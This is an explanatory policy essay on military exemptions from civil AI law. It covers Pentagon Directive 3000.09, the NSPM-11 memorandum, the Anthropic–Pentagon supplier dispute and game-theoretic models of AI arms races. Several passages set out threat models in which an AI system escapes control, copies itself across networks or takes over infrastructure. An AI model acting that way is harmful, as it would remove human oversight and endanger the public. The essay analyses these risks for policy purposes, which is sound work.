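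In the closest cases on record, one supplier replaced another. Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over its work. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military uses of Claude, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google all agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. But these changes resulted from staff protests and a contract dispute, not from companies avoiding a civil AI law.

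Ukraine offers a partial parallel. Brave1, a government-backed defence technology programme, invites foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. Sullivan quotes its head as saying there is "no need to wait months for testing permits". Companies are taking risky work to a place with fewer rules, though they are avoiding weapons-testing permits rather than AI regulation. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk if a test goes wrong.

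Whether an AI law would have the same effect depends partly on money. Vogiatzoglou argued about the EU exemption that a separate product for security agencies may not be profitable. That is plausible for a small European agency but less so for the Pentagon. According to CSIS, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Displacement also takes time, and companies have had little to avoid so far because many of the EU Act's heaviest duties don't apply yet.

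### Return to civilian life

In the EU, a military system comes under the AI Act as soon as anyone uses it for a civilian purpose. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. By the time a police force adopts an army's surveillance software, its developers have already chosen the data, trained the model and built in their assumptions. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that regulators can't fully examine any of this afterwards. The training data may be secret or come from people who never consented, and a model can't easily unlearn it. Ajanovic adds that developers design such systems to treat people as potential threats, an assumption poorly suited to surveillance of ordinary public places.

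Dangerous systems are most likely to get through a military exemption by being lawfully resold. Besliu mentions the Spanish company Indra, which leads an EU-funded project on automating the handling of cyber incidents in military networks and also markets an AI product for both defence and civil infrastructure. The German company Hensoldt works on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and makes computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says nobody has yet used these computers for civilian purposes. Neither company has explained what stops data and tools from passing between its military and civilian work. These examples show an opportunity for military technology to reach civilian use, but not that harm has resulted.

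Theft has a clear precedent in ordinary software. In April 2017 an anonymous group published a hacking tool that security researchers attribute to the US National Security Agency. Within about a month, attackers had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The tool used no AI, but an AI model is also a set of files that anyone can copy and run on suitable hardware, and the country that built it cannot enforce its laws against a thief abroad. If Khlaaf and colleagues are right about attacks by query, a thief might not even need the files, because they can train an imitation on the model's answers.

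### Pressure on the civil rules

An exempt military sector could also weaken civil rules even if no system changes hands. Armed forces adopt AI quickly, their suppliers gain money and experience, and regulated companies complain that they are falling behind. A government that regards AI as a source of national strength may then relax the civil rules.

There is good evidence that the exempt sector is moving fast. Sullivan describes how the Pentagon's AI strategy pressures its own units by reviewing the funding of any exercise that fails to "meaningfully incorporate" AI. In mid-2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It bought competing products at the same time, which few private companies could afford, so that it wouldn't depend on any one supplier.

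It is much less certain that military speed leads to weaker civil rules. Sullivan himself remarks that no government seems eager to let comparable AI platforms distribute civilian benefits, so the military's willingness to take risks has not simply spread to the rest of the state. Military interest may even lead to tighter civil rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments that see civilian AI as a military asset to restrict exports, publication and researchers' travel, and they note that controls on AI hardware already exist. These restrictions would keep technology from rivals but do little to make AI safer.

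### How the exemption changes the total risk

A small model shows how these effects combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *c* be the probability that civilian AI causes a disaster in a given year, and *m* the probability that military AI does. If the two are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*),

and over 20 years, if nothing changes, it is

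1 − [(1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)]²⁰.

If civilian AI has a 4% chance of causing a disaster each year (*c*) and military AI has a 1% chance (*m*), civilian AI causes most of the risk. The chance of getting through one year without a disaster is 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504. The chance of getting through 20 such years is 0.9504²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a risk of about 64%.

| Scenario | *c* | *m* | Risk over 20 years |
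|---|---|---|---|
| No effective rules | 4% | 1% | about 64% |
| Rules cut civil risk by 90% | 0.4% | 1% | about 25% |
| Rules end civil risk altogether | 0% | 1% | about 18% |
| Rules cut both risks by 90% | 0.4% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| Rules cut civil risk by 90%, and risky work moves to exempt customers | 0.4% | 3% | about 50% |

Civil rules help a lot here. Cutting *c* by 90% lowers the total from 64% to 25%, even with *m* unchanged. Further civil rules achieve little, because even perfect ones would leave the 18% that *m* alone produces over 20 years. Binding the armed forces as well lowers the total to 10%.

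Displacement does the most damage. If *m* triples because risky work moves to exempt customers, the total rises back to about 50%, which is still better than having no rules. The civil rules would make things worse overall only if *m* rose above about 4.6%, meaning that practically all the risk they removed reappeared in the exempt sector. This could happen if the work became more dangerous there, for example because nobody outside tested it. If only part of the work moves and the military handles it about as carefully as a company would, the rules are still worth having.

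There are no historical data for estimating *c* or *m* because no AI disaster of this size has happened. In the model, the two are also independent and constant, but a bank and an army could both use the same flawed AI system, and both risks would presumably change as AI systems become more capable.

### Whether armed forces are careful enough on their own

Armed forces have good reasons to keep *m* low even without civil law. Weapons that miss or hit their own side lose battles, and officers don't want equipment that might disobey them. Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, told Besliu that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". In the US, according to Albergotti, military lawyers scrutinise the long-standing target lists, and human reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before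 a strike.

How much an army's self-interest protects everyone else depends on who suffers when a system fails. An army will look hard for faults that endanger its own soldiers, but it has less reason to look for faults that kill foreign civilians. It has more reason to guard against losing control of a very capable system, because it would probably be among the victims.

AI is also harder to test than older weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in East Asia, and engineers who keep adjusting it to pass the European tests can make this worse without noticing. Certification procedures date from conventional weapons and offer little guidance on such faults. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. So the department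 does measure performance, and it has judged a system with that error rate useful. That judgment may be reasonable if analysts check every label, but much less so if they work through a thousand targets a day.

Armies may also test how fast a system works and not whether it helps win a war, so a system can pass and still bring a country little benefit for the harm it does. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says these systems mainly serve to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. They don't assess whether more strikes bring victory, and he thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

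Armies may also be slower than companies to learn from their mistakes with AI. Companies often find out quickly when their AI fails, because a judge notices an invented citation or a rejected job applicant sues. Sullivan argues that military AI is an "abnormal" technology partly because secrecy and rivalry weaken this kind of correction. Outsiders can't see classified data, courts defer to the government or dismiss cases that involve state secrets, and officers are under pressure to report success. Even insiders often can't establish what happened on the ground. Military researchers found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, a problem that AI could reduce or multiply.

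The Minab strike supports much of this. One analyst's warning stayed in a separate system for years, and by September the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published it. Palantir did change its software, however. According to a person familiar with the matter, Maven now re-checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and has already caught some. So correction is possible, at least after a mistake that killed more than a hundred children and was reported around the world. The 2019 strike in Syria drew far less attention. The Pentagon opened a second review after the US broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

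### Whether the military share is small, and whether civil rules reach it anyway

Military AI might be only a small part of the danger. Companies build the frontier models, and armed forces are mostly their customers, so *m* could be far below *c* for the risk that a very capable system escapes human control. If *m* were 0.1% in the model, reducing civil risk by 90% would cut the 20-year total from about 57% to about 10%, and ending the military risk as well would remove only another two points. The exemption would then be a minor flaw in a very useful law. But civil rules can do little about escalation between states, where *m* is most of the risk because nearly all the systems that could cause it are military.

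Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, makes a different objection. Her paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that exemptions can't insulate armed forces from civil rules, because both sectors draw on the same technology and suppliers. She describes three ways for civil rules to get through:

- Rules that shape the market affect what there is to buy. Requirements for general-purpose models could change the models that armies use, even where military uses are exempt. Limits on police surveillance could make counterterrorism tools dearer, since developers would have fewer customers to share the cost.
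- Courts may interpret civil laws in ways that affect armed forces outside combat, for example on liability.
- Compliance can add costs or security risks that suppliers pass on. A public register of AI models, for instance, could help an enemy work out what military tools are based on.

Cheverton warns defence officials about these effects and wants them to join the civil debate. People who fear dangerous deployments might welcome some of these effects. She also recommends that military technical standards follow civil ones as far as possible, partly to save money and partly because military and civilian aircraft that use AI may have to share airspace. Nearly all of this is about what "could" happen, and she doesn't measure how much civil rules have changed any military system. The paper's sponsor was Primer, a contractor that Khlaaf and colleagues mention for advertising automatic targeting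 reports.

The mechanism is nonetheless plausible, more so for some rules than others. If a law makes a company test a general-purpose model for dangerous behaviour and protect it from theft before selling it, an army that buys the model benefits too. Model-level restrictions can therefore affect military uses despite an exemption, while application-level restrictions mostly can't, except by raising the price of some tools. But developers retrain commercial models on military data, and the original test results may not hold for the retrained versions.

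With the invented numbers, if shared suppliers passed on enough safety to halve *m* to 0.5%, civil rules that cut *c* by 90% would leave a 20-year risk of about 17% instead of 25%. That would be a considerable gain from a law that doesn't mention armies, but Khlaaf and colleagues' main recommendation could undo it. They suggest that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. This would spare armed forces some of those models' hidden weaknesses, but it would also cut them off from any safety measures that civil law had forced on the suppliers. They also acknowledge that models an army built for itself would still make mistakes and could still leak their data.

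## What limits military AI when civil law does not apply

Armed forces exempt from civil AI law must still follow international humanitarian law, their own ministry's directives and sometimes a supplier's terms. The protection these rules give depends on who checks compliance, who can change them and which dangers they don't cover.

### The law of war and the review of new weapons

Commanders must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, strike only military targets, and take feasible precautions to verify them. These duties bind people, so software can't take them over. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the people who plan and launch the attack have to make those judgements in advance about targets they haven't seen.

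Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia and China. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has had its own rule on legal reviews since 1974.

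A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. The reviewer then applies the general rules, asking whether the weapon by its nature causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, engineering data are mostly enough to answer these questions. For an AI weapon, the reviewer needs test results, and the law doesn't set an acceptable error rate. If a drone mistakes one tractor in twenty for an armoured vehicle, a lawyer might approve it for an empty desert but reject it for farmland at harvest time. The error rate could also change with the next software update, and the weapon would then need another review.

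Each state reviews its own weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article doesn't oblige it to publish the result or disclose that a review took place, and only a minority of parties have publicly described a standing procedure. But the Protocol is hard to leave quickly, because a party must give a year's notice and, if it is at war when the year ends, stays bound until the war is over.

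A government can change its review procedure much more easily. On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their review of such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. Ten days may well be enough to review a radio jammer, but it is less clearly enough for a weapon that finds its targets by machine learning, because the lawyer has to judge whether the test conditions resembled those where soldiers will use it.

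Reviewers of new weapons can catch one kind of loss of control. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, so a drone swarm that regularly strays into the next town should fail review. But reviewers judge a weapon by its expected use. If a swarm passes every test and then strays once, that is probably an accident, not a violation.

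Humanitarian law mostly does not cover the larger fear, that an AI system takes over infrastructure and keeps control of it. The rules on attacks apply in armed conflict, but an AI agent could escape control in peacetime, even before deployment. The agent also might not be a weapon. Weapons reviewers would not normally examine a program that plans supply convoys or defends a computer network, however capable it was. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software such as Maven counts as a means or method of warfare.

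Humanitarian law also does little to prevent escalation. A machine that wrongly returns fire across a border may hit only soldiers and break none of the targeting rules, but still start a war. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, but it has no procedure for reviewing weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A defence ministry can set detailed rules for itself. The main American example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't require a human to approve every strike, though people often think it does. A commander could arguably meet the standard by deciding where and when to release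 a weapon that then picks its own targets.

Its main safeguard for such weapons is a *senior review*. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must then approve it before anyone fields it.

In the first review, reviewers verify that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. In the second review, they check whether realistic tests have confirmed this and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each stage also requires a legal review.

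Many systems never reach the three officials, because of exceptions for some weapons and because the directive doesn't apply to others at all:

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone shows an operator possible targets, and the operator picks each one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A missile homes in on one column of tanks that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
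| A drone searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| A crewed ship's gun shoots down a barrage of missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but within an exception for local defence | No |
| The same gun can also choose to fire at people | Autonomous, since the exception covers only equipment as targets | Yes |
| A program breaks into enemy networks and chooses what to attack | Outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities | No |
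| Software ranks targets for an officer, who orders the strikes | Apparently outside, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | No |

The directive deals fairly well with weapons that can switch between waiting for human approval and attacking independently, because an army that follows it can't avoid its requirements by changing a setting. A weapon with any autonomous mode outside the exceptions needs the review, and commanders need new approval to modify an approved weapon to operate outside its category.

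The Pentagon directive also addresses loss of control more directly than Article 36 does. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", operators need clear procedures for switching functions off, and someone has to keep monitoring the weapon after fielding. However, the directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system. An AI agent that could copy itself across networks would more likely come from one of those categories than from a missile programme. Even for weapons, the directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is acceptable.

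Everyone who checks compliance works for the Department of Defense, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has added a little outside scrutiny. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, records a provision on notifying Congress of such waivers, though notification does not give legislators a vote on them.

The review's effect is hard to judge. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or perhaps developers designed their weapons to stay within the exceptions. The second explanation would count in the directive's favor,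 because the prospect of a review would have kept humans choosing the targets.

### What one president forbade and the next replaced

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which covered AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. A framework issued with it listed uses that were forbidden outright. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

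- remove a human from actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons,
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, accountable staff,
- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech,
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone.

Some items on the list banned only what was already illegal. The rules on nuclear weapons and casualty estimates went further and covered systems that civil AI law exempts. For less extreme but high-impact uses, the framework required testing and risk assessment, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

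On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has no comparable public list. It forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Officials had 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, and to issue a classified annex. Some specific prohibitions could therefore return, possibly in the annex, which the public can't read.

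The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) argues that faster adoption and clear accountability go together. Civil liberties advocates disagreed, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service". The nuclear principle survives elsewhere because Congress wrote a similar one into a defence act in December 2024, but that version is a statement of policy with no penalty for violating it.

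NSPM-11, like Biden's memorandum, has a standard clause under which it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Someone an agency wrongly targeted could sue under the Constitution or a statute, if one applied, but not for a breach of either memorandum.

Trump also ordered the Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect its personnel and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. He was worried about the speed of the rewrite as well as its possible content. There are reasonable arguments for revising the directive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that its definitions should be updated but not replaced.

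The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon had published no new version by late September, and none appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be the public rule. If a president can order the department to replace its main safeguard within three months, the new version could be stricter, but suppliers, allies and soldiers can't count on the rule staying the same.

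### Rules on paper and in the office

The Pentagon also has rules for AI that isn't in a weapon, though some are closer to advice. In 2021 it adopted six tenets of "responsible AI", including continuous monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a review of these tenets on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes what the auditors learned from officials on ten of the more than 300 projects in development.

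Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but those caveats don't apply to the staffing shortage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people, but it had filled only three posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

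Meanwhile the department is building an organisation to field autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a schedule under which it should begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems rapidly. That mission does not conflict with Directive 3000.09, but it means a four-star headquarters will have reason to push weapons through the reviews.

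Internal rules can tighten or loosen. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires a human to review and approve AI-written changes to safety-critical code. This helps protect against faulty or sabotaged programs. By contrast, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revision that lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive even the department's own list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and governmentwide policy.

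Other countries have mostly published principles. NATO's members agreed in 2021 that their military AI should be lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable, governable and protected against bias. "Governable" means roughly that people can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Each member applies the principles to its own forces, and NATO cannot block a weapon that does not meet them. Japan revised its defence AI policy on 27 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* reports that the new policy requires humans to bear "ultimate command and responsibility", whereas the old one required only human involvement, and that it warns staff against accepting AI recommendations blindly.

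China's government has published papers for UN meetings that urge states to keep weapons under human control and comply with humanitarian law. It does not appear to have published anything like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which names the officials who must approve a weapon and the conditions they must verify. The Chinese army may well have such rules, but outsiders cannot tell, and a rival planning for the worst will probably assume it has none.

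### When a supplier says no

A company's *usage policy*, the terms on which customers may use its models, can rule out military applications that no statute or directive forbids. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has been the most serious test of such restrictions so far.

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract in July 2025 and was one of four AI companies to win one in the middle of that year. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's court filing on what followed. The Pentagon was already using Claude under a usage policy written for the government, but in September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

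The department did not accept the remaining two. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth notified Anthropic that he had designated it a supply-chain risk, which blocked defence contractors from using the company's technology in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic had given up a good deal by then, and its two remaining limits did not cover most military uses of AI. Claude reportedly ranked targets in the Iran war, which neither limit forbids as long as an officer orders the strikes. Anthropic also had little means of checking compliance, because a supplier normally sees little of what happens on a classified network. It has to trust the customer or hope that the model declines forbidden requests.

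Hegseth had issued two designations under separate laws, so overturning one did not lift the other. Anthropic challenged the first, issued under a defence procurement statute, before Judge Rita Lin in California. She struck it down in August 2026 because the department had violated the company's right to free speech. The second rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, which lets agencies exclude suppliers who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what they sell. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one.

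Part of the disagreement in Washington was over the word "manipulate." Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read it to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, so that the law covers a supplier who restricts how its product works, whatever the motive. Anthropic replies that Congress aimed the statute at hostile foreign actors and that the majority has stretched it to cover potentially every government contractor. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires. The majority considered any such failure harmless because hearing from Anthropic first wouldn't have changed his decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

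Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

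### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a serious argument that doesn't depend on the wording of the statute. Voters choose the government, Congress can pass laws to restrain it, and officers answer to both, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. "All lawful uses" still excludes war crimes and unconstitutional surveillance. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander using software from six companies would have to follow six sets of private rules, and might find out mid-operation that one of them forbade the next step. Letting suppliers set conditions would also protect a company with worse judgement, such as one that refused to support a war because of its owner's business abroad.

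*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief in which a think tank close to Trump used Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models against the company. The reasoning is presumably that if the technology is that dangerous, a private company shouldn't decide how the state may use it.

One argument for Anthropic's side is that declining to sell something isn't governing, since the Pentagon remained free to buy autonomous weapons software from someone else or write its own. The developer is also likely to know best where a model fails, and Anthropic has argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without a human. On surveillance, it has said the law lags behind what AI can do with data that agencies may lawfully buy. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other ex-officials supported the company in court.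 *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that supporters claimed in their briefs, among other things, that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

The democratic objection is persuasive about who should have the final say, but much less so as a defence of the designation. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract, whereas labelling the company a security risk also stops other firms from using its product in their Pentagon work. The objection would be stronger if elected legislators had set the limits. On autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly asked for notifications and reports, while the substantive rule is a directive that the department itself can rewrite, so in practice "lawful" leaves the executive branch a lot of room to set its own limits.

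### Why one refusal achieves little

A refusal prevents a use only if nobody else will supply it, and Anthropic's rivals were willing to work with the Pentagon. Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use, and they decide independently. A single supplier would block the use 80% of the time. With four suppliers, all must refuse to block it, which would happen only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the threat of punishment lowered each company's chance of refusing to 50%, the four would block the use only about 6% of the time.

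Companies base their decisions partly on what their competitors do, and when one refuses a contract, another can take it. Restraint would be more likely if they refused together, but competitors who agreed not to serve a customer could face trouble under competition law. A lone refusal can still cause delay, because the military has to approve another model and adapt its software to it, and it may leave the military with a worse product. One such refusal also led to a public dispute, through which outsiders learned that the Pentagon wanted to remove all of a supplier's extra limits.

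NSPM-11 reduces even these costs to the government. Trump gave officials 120 days to revise procurement so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. He also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year at a time.

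One of those policies limits a supplier's control over its product after the sale. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a pilot could lose a targeting system because of a dispute over terms, or an enemy might gain access to the vendor's means of disabling it.

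But the same switch could be a safeguard. Without it, a developer that discovered after delivery that its model had a hidden flaw or behaved dangerously in unfamiliar conditions could warn the Pentagon and propose a fix, but couldn't withdraw the model on its own. The decision would rest with the people who most need the system at the time. Whether that makes an accident more likely depends on how fast they respond to a warning. A contract could require them to suspend the model or explain why not by a set deadline, which would preserve military control and still give the developer's warning some effect.

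Developers can do little to enforce usage policies on models they publish for anyone to download and modify. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products. A licence might still prohibit some uses, but once a ministry runs such a model on its own computers, the developer has no service to withdraw and would probably never learn of a breach.

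## Why states decline to restrict themselves, and how many must join

A directive such as the Pentagon's, or a supplier's terms, limits only one country's armed forces. That country's government is more likely to loosen the limits if it expects a rival to deploy the same application regardless. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps identify when a state would restrain itself on its own and when it would first want a binding promise from its rival.

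### A game between two states

Suppose two rivals can each deploy a dangerous AI application or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one deploys alone, it gains a military advantage, *A*, and its rival loses the same amount. Both also bear an expected harm, *D*, because the system might start a war by accident or escape control. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out and the second deployment adds a further harm, *e*. A state that deploys alone gets *A* − *D* and its rival gets −*A* − *D*, while two states that both deploy get −*D* − *e* each.

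The table sets *A* at 10 and varies the two harms. The numbers are invented, and only their order affects what each state does.

| | *D* = 4, *e* = 4 | *D* = 12, *e* = 4 | *D* = 12, *e* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One deploys alone | 6, and −14 for its rival | −2, and −22 for its rival | −2, and −22 for its rival |
| Both deploy | −8 each | −16 each | −24 each |
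| Best reply if the rival holds back | Deploy | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best reply if the rival deploys | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |

With *D* and *e* both at 4, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state scores better by deploying, whatever its rival does, so both deploy and end up at −8, although both would have preferred 0. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that the Dutch defence minister used this term for governments' position on military AI at a summit in February.

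When *D* rises to 12, the game becomes an *assurance* game. Neither state wants to deploy alone any more, but each would still rather deploy than be the only one holding back. If *e* also rises to 12, each state does best by holding back whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty.

The rule behind the table is simple. A state whose rival holds back compares *A* with *D*. A state whose rival deploys compares *A* with *e*, because it will suffer *D* either way. (With *D* at 4 and *e* at 12, each state would want to deploy only if the other didn't. Game theorists call this *chicken*, and it is dangerous because each may gamble that the other will back down.)

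In the assurance game, with *D* at 12 and *e* at 4, a state does better by holding back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will do the same. If *D* were 20, the threshold would be about 38%.

The size of *e* depends on how likely a single deployment is to end in disaster. Suppose a catastrophe would do 18 units of harm to each state, and each deployment has a two-in-three chance of causing one. Then *D* is 12. Two independent deployments cause a catastrophe with probability 8/9, which brings the expected harm to 16, so the second deployment adds only 4, and this is *e*. Once the rival has deployed, catastrophe is already likely, and a state loses little more by deploying too. Now suppose the catastrophe would do 1,200 units of harm, but each deployment has only a 1% chance of causing it. *D* is again 12, but *e* is almost 12 as well, and holding back is best whatever the rival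 does. A government that thinks one deployment would probably be fatal may therefore be more tempted to match its rival than one that fears a small chance of something far worse.

The game also assumes that the harm falls on the two players. If an unreliable targeting program mostly kills civilians in a third country, the states that deploy it may count their own *D* and *e* as close to zero. Each then scores about 0 whether both deploy or both hold back, so neither has a selfish reason to negotiate.

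Which of these problems a government faces therefore depends on what it believes about the danger and how far it trusts its rival. The two governments may also disagree. If one puts *D* at 4 and the other at 12, with *e* at 4 for both, the first deploys whatever the second does. The second expects this and deploys too. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, seems to reflect a belief that *A* is larger than *D*.

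### Whether rivals in advanced AI face a prisoner's dilemma

Most of the formal work on why states decline to restrict themselves concerns AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rather than drones or targeting software. People who want their country to race towards AGI usually assume that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that assumption, arguing that racing sacrifices safety, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too.

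Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. The United States would race because it expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first, and losing control of a system powerful enough to win a war would be dangerous. They conclude that the states face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the assurance game.

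Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, put numbers on where one game ends and the next begins. Each of two states can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, or pause, which slows it down but removes the risk. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. Their formulas give these results for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they consider:

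- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

So a government would pause alone only if it thought the catastrophe was about nine times as bad as victory is good. If the outcome of the race is harder to predict, cutting corners helps a state less, and doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up.

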